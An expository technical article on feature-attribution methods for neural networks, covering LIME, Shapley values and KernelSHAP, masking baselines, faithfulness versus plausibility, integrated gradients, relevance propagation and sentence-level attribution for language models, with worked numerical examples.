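# Feature-based explanations of neural networks: post-hoc explainers and models that select their own rationales

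## What a feature-based explanation is

A feature-based explanation identifies the parts of an input that a machine-learning model's prediction depends on. The parts are words for a text, pixels or patches of pixels for an image, and columns for a row of a table. Researchers have built such explanations mainly for neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through a very long chain of non-linear functions. Writing out the whole chain would explain any prediction completely, but Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a person could not use it. A short list of the words that mattered is less complete but much easier to use.

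Camburu gives a medical example of why a feature-based explanation is useful. Neural networks were much better than older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. But in the training records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. A model that learns this pattern will rate an asthmatic patient as fairly safe. Users can't detect the problem from the model's accuracy if the test records contain the same pattern, but they can detect it if an explanation lists asthma among the reasons for a low-risk prediction.

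Camburu illustrates the two forms an explanation can take with a model that predicts a rating of 4 stars out of 5 from the one-line review "The movie was very good." One form gives every word a number. Here "good" gets 3, "very" gets 1 and the other words get 0, since 3 and 1 already add up to 4. The other form is just a set of words, {"very", "good"}. These two forms still organise the field in 2026. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call them attribution vectors and selected rationales. They add that people often turn a vector into a set by keeping the few features with the highest numbers. The set can't be turned back into the vector, because it doesn't record how much more "good" counted than "very".

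Some vocabulary makes this exact. A *feature* is one unit of the input, such as a word, a table column or a superpixel (a group of neighbouring or similar pixels). The *target model* m is the model whose prediction needs explaining. It receives an input x made up of features x₁ to xₙ and returns m(x), which is the predicted number in a regression task and the probability of the predicted class in a classification task. An *importance weight* wᵢ is a signed number for how far feature xᵢ moved the prediction, and in which direction. Many methods aim for weights that add up:

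w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = m(x) − m(b)

Here b is the *baseline input*, one that carries no information, such as an all-black image or a string of zero vectors in place of words. In the film example, m(b) is 0 stars, so the weights must sum to 4.

### Masking, and what suffices for a prediction

*Masking* means removing a word and running the model again to see what the word contributed. Deletion shortens the input, here to "The movie was good.", and works only if the model accepts inputs of varying length. Replacement keeps the length the same by substituting something neutral, such as a zero vector or, in an image, a black patch.

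The neutral value is a matter of choice. In a table of patients, for example, an age of zero describes a newborn, not a patient of unknown age. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual options: a vector of zeros, the population average, values drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Different options give different weights for the same prediction, and their survey concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for those inputs may mean little.

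Even so, most of the well-known methods depend on removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods do this, and that each is defined by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure without them, and how to condense the measurements into a readable explanation. The simplest occlusion method replaces one feature at a time with zeros, measures the prediction and reports each drop. L2X, which trains a network to select features, measures how closely the prediction from a few features matches the prediction from all of them, and reports those few. The measurements must be condensed because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The five-word film review has 32, and a twenty-word review has more than a million. The paper traces the reasoning behind removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for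 a cause by comparing two cases that differ in a single circumstance. Some methods don't remove features, including those that compute how the output responds to infinitely small changes in the input.

Masking also gives the subset form its definition. For a set of features S, let m(S) be the prediction that the model makes with everything outside S masked. Then S is a *sufficient subset* if

m(S) = m(x)

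The whole input always passes this test, so the definition needs a second condition to be of any use. S is a *minimal sufficient subset* if it is sufficient and

m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every proper subset S′ of S

Suppose the film model returns 3 stars given only "good", 1 star given only "very", and 4 stars given both, and the other three words never affect its output. Then {"movie", "very", "good"} is sufficient but not minimal, since "movie" can be removed without changing the prediction. The set {"very", "good"} is minimal. Minimality requires checking every proper subset, not just those missing one feature. If S contains one word that adds 1 to the prediction and another that subtracts 1, removing either changes the prediction but removing both restores it, so S is not minimal even though it passes every single-word deletion test.

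In practice, the equality has to be approximate, because two real-valued outputs rarely match exactly. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) therefore require only almost the same prediction. In their examples, sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and two scores count as different if they differ by at least 0.1. With a looser tolerance, smaller sets of features can count as sufficient.

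One input can have several minimal sufficient subsets. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that scores the taste of a beer and gives "Tastes good, refreshing." a score of 0.6. It would give the same score to {"Tastes", "good"} and to {"Tastes", "refreshing"}, so each is a complete explanation of this kind, and a method that returns only one of them doesn't show that the other is also sufficient. A model may also need every word of its input, in which case the only minimal sufficient subset is the input itself and the explanation is uninformative.

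### How the methods differ

Camburu sorts explanation methods by when they produce the explanation, how much access to the model they need, and how much of the model they cover.

A *post-hoc explainer* is a separate method for explaining a target model after it has been trained, without changing it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the standard example. It fits a simple linear model to the target model's predictions on masked versions of one input and reports the coefficients. A *self-explanatory model* produces an explanation as part of making its prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built one from two networks in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A *selector* (their "generator") picks some words from a review, and a *predictor* (their "encoder") receives only those words and predicts the rating. The selected words are the *rationale*. In one beer review,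 for example, the rationale for a five-star rating for looks should be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model learns which words to pick from the ratings alone, without labeled rationales, under a penalty for selecting many words or scattered ones.

Camburu's thesis calls this model RCNN, after the recurrent convolutional layers Lei and colleagues used to build it. It is unrelated to R-CNN, which detects objects in images.

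A post-hoc explainer cannot harm the target model's accuracy, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists among its main advantages. A model with a built-in explainer trains both parts together, which can raise or lower its accuracy. Camburu reports that Lei and colleagues' model lost no accuracy on sentiment analysis, and that a question-answering model trained on human-written explanations became more accurate.

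An explainer applied from outside may misdescribe the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for the growing interest in models with built-in explanations, which the literature also calls "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody has tested it. Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs the words it reads. Several researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation before later experiments cast doubt on them.

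*Black-box* explainers only feed the model inputs and read its outputs, so they can be used on a model whose owner keeps its workings private. However, they may pick up correlations between inputs and outputs that do not reflect how the model works inside. *White-box* explainers need access to the model's architecture. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline input to the real one. The distinction is not entirely sharp. Camburu counts LIME and Anchors (which looks for a set of features that keeps the prediction the same) as black-box methods, while Madsen and colleagues put both in a separate class because they also draw on a dataset.

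Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one prediction, and a *global* one covers the whole model. A permutation test gives a global explanation by shuffling one column of a table across all rows and recording how much the model's errors increase. Another global method is to train a decision tree to imitate the network. Camburu doubts that an interpretable model can reproduce every irregularity of a highly non-linear one, so the tree may wrongly explain an individual prediction by the network. The methods in the table below are all local.

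| Method | Form of explanation | Access to a target model | Trains a network in order to explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | weights | queries | no; fits a small linear model for each input |
| SHAP | weights | queries or internals, depending on the version | no |
| Integrated gradients | weights | internals | no |
| LS-Tree | weights, which also serve to measure interactions between words | queries | no |
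| Anchors | subset | queries | no |
| L2X | subset | queries | yes, a selector |
| RCNN | subset | none; contains its own predictor | yes, selector and predictor together |
| INVASE | subset | none; contains its own predictor | yes, selector and predictor together |
| CAR | subset | none; contains its own predictor | yes, selector and predictor together |

### Faithful, plausible, comprehensive

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. *Plausibility* is how far the explanation agrees with what a person would point to. An explanation can be plausible but completely unfaithful. Suppose a model has learned from its training reviews that the word "bottle" means a positive review, and ignores everything else. It reads "The bottle looked plain but the beer was very good." and predicts a positive rating. The explanation {"very", "good"} would seem right to a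 reader, but the model didn't use those words. Masking them leaves the prediction unchanged, while masking "bottle" removes the model's only reason to predict a positive rating.

Camburu, who gives the "bottle" example, describes a subtler version. A selector might return {"bottle", "very", "good"}. This set is sufficient and includes the word that determined the prediction, but a reader who sees "very good" has no reason to suspect "bottle". Only the minimality condition would have reduced the set to "bottle".

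Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people in their work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

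How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Highlights that merely look right can still help someone label texts faster, as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) acknowledges, but a developer looking for a word like "bottle" needs faithful ones. So does a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision. Agreeing on how to measure faithfulness is harder than agreeing on its definition, since they also show that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

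An explanation is *comprehensive* if the features it leaves out do not suffice for the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) introduced comprehensiveness as a requirement on rationales, alongside sufficiency and compactness (few words, in unbroken stretches). One beer review in that paper calls the beer cloudy, says that it "looks pretty gross" and compares it to swamp water. The words "pretty gross" might be enough for a negative prediction, which would make them a sufficient subset. They are not comprehensive, because a model given only the rest of the review would still have the comparison to swamp water and could make the same prediction. Minimality and comprehensiveness therefore conflict whenever a text makes its point more than once, because a comprehensive explanation must then include more evidence than the prediction needs.

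## LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values both turn a model's predictions on masked inputs into one weight per feature. LIME fits a linear model to those predictions, while Shapley values average how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to each possible set of other features. Shapley values can also be written as the solution to a linear regression on masked inputs, and the two methods differ in how much each masked input counts in the regression.

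### How LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain any classifier. LIME first describes the input as a set of parts that a person can recognise. The parts of a written review are its words, even if the classifier itself works on long vectors of numbers that represent them. The parts of a photograph are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0), so the original input is a row of ones.

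1. Pick a random number of parts to keep, choose that many at random, and mask the others. Masked words disappear from the text and masked superpixels turn grey.
2. Run the target model on the masked version z and record its prediction m(z), which for a classifier is the probability of the class in question.
3. Give the masked version a weight according to its closeness to the original input x:

   π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

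D is cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images, and σ is the *kernel width*, which sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. After N such samples, fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is masked. The fit minimises the sum of π(z)(m(z) − g(z))² over the samples and gives at most K parts a non-zero weight.
5. Report the K weights as the explanation.

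Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. It then fits the weights of the chosen parts by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues' main example is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, which Ribeiro and colleagues collected separately, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test posts. Choosing by test accuracy would have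 meant picking the worse classifier, but crowd workers who compared explanations of the two were good at picking the better one.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

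These experiments show that LIME can help people notice a bad model. The same paper also tested faithfulness more directly, using classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The test was fairly easy, because the explanations were also ten words long and wrongly listed words did not lower the score.

### Settings that change a LIME explanation

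A small example shows how much the coefficients of the linear fit can depend on the kernel width. The model returns the largest of three numbers, m(x) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃), the input is (5, 4, 0), and masking replaces a number with zero. There are eight masked versions, counting the original and the fully masked one. A linear fit that uses each version once and weights them equally gives the three features coefficients of 3, 2 and 0.

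Suppose now that a version with k masked features has weight exp(−k/σ²). With σ at about 0.85, each additional masked feature cuts the weight to a quarter, and the fit gives coefficients of 1.8, 0.8 and 0. As σ approaches zero, the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0, because close to the full input, masking the 4 changes nothing while the 5 is still there, and masking the 5 lowers the maximum only from 5 to 4. A wider kernel gives more weight to the versions where the 5 is missing and the 4 determines the output. Two analysts using different kernel widths could therefore apply the same method correctly to the same prediction, and one could report that the second feature has no influence while the other reports that it has two-thirds the influence of the first.

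Covert and colleagues prove this more generally. A kernel that gives weight only to versions with at most one feature masked reproduces simple occlusion, and one that weights all versions equally gives the Banzhaf values that LS-Tree builds on. Banzhaf values are closely related to Shapley values.

LIME draws its masked versions at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise. They used 15,000 samples per explanation in their main experiments. On a laptop, 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, but explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around 10 minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. More samples reduce the random variation, but they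 don't help determine which kernel width is right.

Segmentation, the division of an image into superpixels, limits what an explanation can show. If one superpixel covers both a dog's ear and the snow behind it, they share a single weight, so the explanation can't separate their effects. When Lundberg and Lee compared LIME with their own method on images of handwritten digits, they replaced its superpixels with single pixels because this improved LIME's results. Some behaviour can't be explained with any segmentation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches can't explain because the tone covers the whole image. They also warn that a linear fit may be unfaithful if the original model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled predictions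 and showing users the result.

Practitioners have to choose all these settings, usually without knowing the right answer. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, point out that practitioners can adjust them until an explanation "looks right". This tends to make the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

### The Shapley formula and its three properties

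Lloyd Shapley devised his values in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn a sum together and have to divide it fairly. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is the sum to divide. The weight of feature xᵢ is

wᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S ∪ {xᵢ}) − m(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out xᵢ, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when xᵢ joins S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before xᵢ. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes when the features join one at a time in random order.

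For max(5, 4, 0), the 5 raises the maximum from 0 to 5 if it joins before the 4, and from 4 to 5 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orderings, so the 5's weight is the average, (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The 4 adds 4 if it joins before the 5 and nothing if it joins after, so its weight is 2. The 0 never changes the maximum, so its weight is 0. The weights add up to 5, the model's output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the approach SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They argue for it based on three properties that they think any additive set of weights should have.

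*Local accuracy* is the additive equation from the previous section: the weights must sum to m(x) − m(b).

*Missingness* requires a feature absent from the input to get a weight of zero, so a word that does not occur in a review cannot be part of the explanation. This requirement is mild, and all the earlier methods that Lundberg and Lee examined met it.

*Consistency* compares two models, m and m′. If adding xᵢ changes the output of m by at least as much as it changes the output of m′, whichever other features are present, then the weight of xᵢ must be at least as large for m as for m′. For example, let m be the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and m′ the maximum, again at (5, 4, 0). Adding the 4 always raises the sum by 4, but it raises the maximum by 4 if the 5 is absent and by 0 if it is present. Consistency therefore requires the weight of the 4 to be at least as large for the sum as for the maximum.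 The Shapley values meet this requirement, since they are 4 and 2 respectively.

Building on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley values have all three properties. Any other additive method must sometimes break local accuracy or consistency. The theorem takes the way of masking as given, so each way of masking has its own Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't establish which are best. It also gives no reason to prefer Shapley values to someone who rejects one of the properties. In the example, a narrow-kernel LIME fit breaks local accuracy (1 + 0 + 0 is not 5), but its weights correctly show the effect of masking one number at a time.

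### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee also tested their method against human judgement, assuming that a good explanation of a model should match the one given by people who understand it. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them a story based on the max function. In the story, three men answer questions and win money according to the highest score any of them achieves. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5, and the participant has to divide the credit. The most common division was $3, $2 and $0, which matches the Shapley values.

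A second question concerned a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, because it adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, an average of 1. Lundberg and Lee found that across the two questions, people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods.

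Camburu objects that the paper uses only a graph to imply that all participants divided the credit as 3, 2 and 0, and that it doesn't report the number of participants, their characteristics or the exact guidelines they received. She is partly mistaken, because the graph's caption gives the numbers (52 people for the money question and 30 for the sickness question) and presents the answers as the most common ones. But the caption describes the participants only as "random individuals", and the paper's account of the study does not reproduce the instructions.

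The missing instructions matter because a story about dividing winnings encourages people to think about fairness, which is what Shapley values were designed for. The same people might answer differently if asked which score determined the prize, since the score of 5 alone determined it. The study shows that many people find the Shapley division natural when dividing money, but not that they would read an explanation of a model the same way. Camburu seems right to call for larger and better documented studies before anyone concludes that one kind of explanation is more useful.

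### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from LIME's regression by changing the weights on the masked versions. If s of the n features are present, the weight is

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. KernelSHAP drops the limit of K non-zero weights. The formula gives an infinite weight to two versions, the one with every feature present and the one with every feature masked, since s(n − s) is then zero. The infinite weights force the linear model to match the target model exactly in those two cases, which is how KernelSHAP guarantees local accuracy. In practice, the software uses the two equalities to eliminate two unknowns before it fits the rest.

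The table shows the effect in the max example by comparing the model's output with two linear fits, one that weights all eight versions equally and one that uses the Shapley kernel.

| Numbers left in place | Model's output | Equal-weight fit: 1 + 3z₁ + 2z₂ | Shapley-kernel fit: 3z₁ + 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
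| 5, 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Both fits give the features the same weights, 3, 2 and 0. The equal-weight fit has an intercept of 1, so it predicts 6 for the original input where the model returns 5, which violates local accuracy. It is off by 1 on every row. The Shapley-kernel fit is exact on the first and last rows but is off by 2 on four of the others. Neither describes the function well everywhere, because no linear function can reproduce a maximum.

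The weights match in this example only because the third number has no effect. For the input (5, 4, 3), the equal-weight fit gives 2.25, 1.25 and 0.75, while the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and only the Shapley values add up to 5.

The Shapley kernel also differs from LIME's in shape. LIME gives the most weight to versions with few masked features. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a version with a single feature present has the same weight as a version with a single feature masked, and versions with about half their features masked have the least. With ten features, a version with one feature present has 70 times the weight of a version with five present. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's kernel and other settings as heuristic choices, and show that with those choices the regression does not recover the Shapley values.

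Exact calculation requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input, more than a billion for 30 features, and solving the regression takes additional time that grows with n³. KernelSHAP therefore fits the regression to a sample of the versions. Lundberg and Lee compared it with an older method that estimates each feature's Shapley value separately by random sampling. They tested both on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the target model for similar accuracy, particularly when the regression also penalised non-zero weights.

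Shapley values can be computed faster for models with a known structure. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For a function that returns the maximum of n inputs, sorting the inputs first reduces the computation from the order of n2ⁿ steps to n².

### Filling in the masked features

The max example replaced masked numbers with zero. In a table of patients or loan applicants, zero is rarely a neutral value, so SHAP usually averages the model's predictions over many possible values of the masked features. There are two main ways to choose those values.

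*Marginal* sampling takes them from other rows of the data and ignores the features that remain. If S is the set of features left in place, with values x_S, and R stands for the rest, then

m(S) = E[ m(x_S, X_R) ]

where E is the average over the data. *Conditional* sampling takes the values only from cases that agree with the features left in place:

m(S) = E[ m(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a patient is 70 years old and has smoked for 40 years, and the explainer masks age. Marginal sampling may produce a 20-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. Conditional sampling fills in only ages that occur among people who have smoked that long. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

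In an extreme case, two columns of a table always hold the same value, 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, and the model returns the first column's value without using the second. For a row with 1 in both columns, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the weights must sum to 0.5. Marginal sampling gives 0.5 to the first column and 0 to the second. Conditional sampling gives 0.25 to each, because the second column's value determines the first's and therefore the prediction.

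The argument for marginal sampling is that its answer here accurately reflects the model, which ignores the second column. A method that gives weight to an applicant's postcode merely because it is correlated with income would mislead a lender who wants to know whether the model uses the postcode. The drawback of marginal sampling is that the explainer queries the model on combinations that never occur, such as 0 in one column and 1 in the other.

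Conditional sampling uses only realistic inputs, and Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only way to remove features consistently with the axioms of probability. If a model's output is a probability, its prediction from partial information should be the average of its full predictions over all inputs still possible given that information. Their proof also lets them interpret the resulting weights as the amounts of information that features carry. But the conditional distribution is hard to estimate because few rows in a real table match on many columns at once.

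In practice, the conditional and marginal averages are often confused. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, then assume independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns it into the marginal average. Marginal sampling is also the default in the SHAP software, according to Covert and colleagues. They add that LIME uses a different method for tabular data, replacing a masked value with one drawn from the other possible values. They argue that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

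Carmichael and Scheirer compared SHAP with SHAPR, a variant that approximates conditional sampling. They used models that are sums of separate terms, so each term's true contribution is known. They then measured the cosine distance between the true contributions and each explanation, where 0 means the same direction. On a model of Boston house prices, the average distance was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.111 for SHAPR. On a network trained on small images of handwritten digits, it was 0.049 for SHAP and 0.175 for SHAPR. The result supports marginal sampling for determining what a model computes. It is weaker evidence against conditional sampling in general, because Carmichael and Scheirer define the truth as the model's own terms, and conditional sampling is designed to credit correlated features outside those terms.

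### Explaining the output of a language model

The features of a prompt to a large language model can be tokens (words and word fragments), sentences, or passages from a document supplied as context. Masking works as before, but the output is text rather than a number. If the developer can access the model's internal probabilities, the probability of the original answer given the masked prompt can replace m(S). Many commercial models return only text, so this probability isn't available to fit.

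The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in an example they ran on a laptop. With that many samples, LIME would need 5,000 calls to the language model to explain one answer. Treating sentences rather than tokens as the features helps, much as superpixels do for images, because a prompt of 400 tokens may have only 20 sentences.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid these calls by training a separate explainer in advance. They collect prompts and the target model's responses, split both into sentences, and turn each sentence into a vector. They then train a surrogate on these vectors to return a low score, called an energy, when a prompt and a response belong together and a high one when they do not. The mismatched training examples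 include responses by people or other language models, and pieces of prompts and responses from different conversations.

The surrogate then guides the training of the explainer, a small network that receives a prompt, a response and one or more chosen response sentences y, and picks the prompt sentences that influenced them. If P is the selected part of the prompt and Q the rest, training minimises

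energy(P, y) − energy(Q, y) + a penalty for selecting many sentences

The first term favours a selection that fits the chosen response sentences. The second favours a selection that leaves out nothing else that fits them, which is close to the comprehensiveness requirement. During training, the explainer can also send partly masked prompts to the language model and use the new responses to update the surrogate. Rezaee and colleagues found this step optional on standard benchmarks. Once trained, the explainer makes no calls to the language model.

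Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on open-ended conversation and factual biographies, with three target models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report that its attributions are competitive in quality. However, the method saves calls to the target model by giving up direct evidence of influence. LIME and KernelSHAP measure how the target model's output changes when part of the input being explained is missing. The trained explainer infers influence from patterns across many earlier prompts and responses, and they call the result observational rather than causal. The explainer could select a prompt sentence because it closely matches the answer, even if the model would have written the same answer without it. To rule that out, a user would have to delete the sentence and query the model again.

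## Gradients, relevance propagation and attention

LIME and KernelSHAP run the target model many times to explain one prediction because they rely only on its outputs. With access to the network's internals, an explanation can take much less computation. Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers to calculate how the output responds to each number inside the network. Continuing to the input gives a number for every feature in one backward pass, even for an image with a million pixels.

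That number is the *gradient*, ∂m/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the prediction changes when xᵢ changes very slightly. In a linear model it is the feature's coefficient. People who debug linear models usually look at the coefficient times the feature's value, and many explainers of neural networks likewise report *gradient × input*. A word enters a network as a vector, so the explainer sums the products over the vector's coordinates to get one weight per word.

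### Where the gradient vanishes

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the main weakness of the gradient with a network that has a single input and a single ReLU, a unit that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though x is the only input and replacing it with 0 would lower the output to 0. The output has *saturated*, which means small changes to the input no longer affect it. The same can happen with a film review full of praise. If the model is already almost certain that the review is positive, a slight change to any one word barely moves the prediction, so every word gets a gradient close to zero.

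*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline input b to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along a straight line between them. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a weight of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

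The weights always add up to m(x) − m(b), because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the distance moved, and these changes add up to the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*, and it is the same requirement as local accuracy in SHAP.

Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness requires the weights to add up to that total, so a user can check the sum and use more points if it is off.

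### Integrated gradients and Shapley values compared

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example m(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0).

Points on the straight line have the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere after the start. The gradient there is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so integrated gradients gives them weights of 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0.

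Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. Whether x₁ or x₂ is added first, the minimum stays at 0 until the other is added, which raises it to 1. Each feature is added second in one of the two orderings, so each has a weight of 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The two weights of x₂ are useful for different purposes. A weight of 0 is useful to someone who wants to raise the output, because slightly increasing x₂ would have no effect. But masking x₂ would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so a weight of 0 does not mean that the model could do without x₂.

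Integrated gradients takes less computation than Shapley values, for which following just one ordering of the features in a 100 by 100 pixel image takes 10,000 runs of the network. Shapley values also depend on mixtures of input and baseline, such as (1, 0) and (0, 3) in the example, and in a real image such mixtures may not resemble anything in the training data. Integrated gradients uses only points on the line between the baseline and the input, although a photograph faded towards black is not an ordinary training image either.

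The weights still depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's prediction for the baseline is near zero. Because of the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ), a feature equal to its baseline value always gets a weight of zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a photo of a black cat therefore get zero weight, even if the network recognised the cat by its dark shape.

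Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that, among all possible paths, only the straight line satisfies certain reasonable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It provides four replacement sets of properties, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a defined class of methods.

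There is also some practical evidence that the method finds faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical weights although they had different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions, they found that the word "charles" triggered the prediction of a yes/no question.

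### Passing the score back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it passes back shares of the prediction instead of gradients. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, until it reaches the input. The basic rule for unit i is

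Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ] Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share that unit j in the layer above has received, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the strength of its connection to j.

Suppose a network gives the film review 4 stars, and two hidden units contribute 3 and 1 to this score. Two-thirds of the first unit's value comes from "good" and one-third from "very", while the second unit's value comes entirely from "good". LRP then assigns 2 + 1 = 3 to "good" and 1 to "very". The total is 4 in every layer, which is why Sarpong and Commey describe LRP as defined by a conservation rule. Conservation is only approximate if the network has bias terms (constants added inside each unit), since these also receive part of the score.

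DeepLIFT applies a similar idea to differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input, records how much each unit changes, and passes the change in the output back in proportion. In the saturated example, the output changes by 1 and the input by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and the weight of x is 0.5 × 2 = 1. x gets this weight even though the curve is flat there, because DeepLIFT compares the outputs at the baseline and the input and ignores the slope at x.

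LRP and DeepLIFT are closely related to the gradient methods. Sarpong and Commey note that a standard version of LRP gives the same weights as gradient × input in ReLU networks without bias terms, and that DeepLIFT's basic rule approaches integrated gradients when the differences from the baseline are small.

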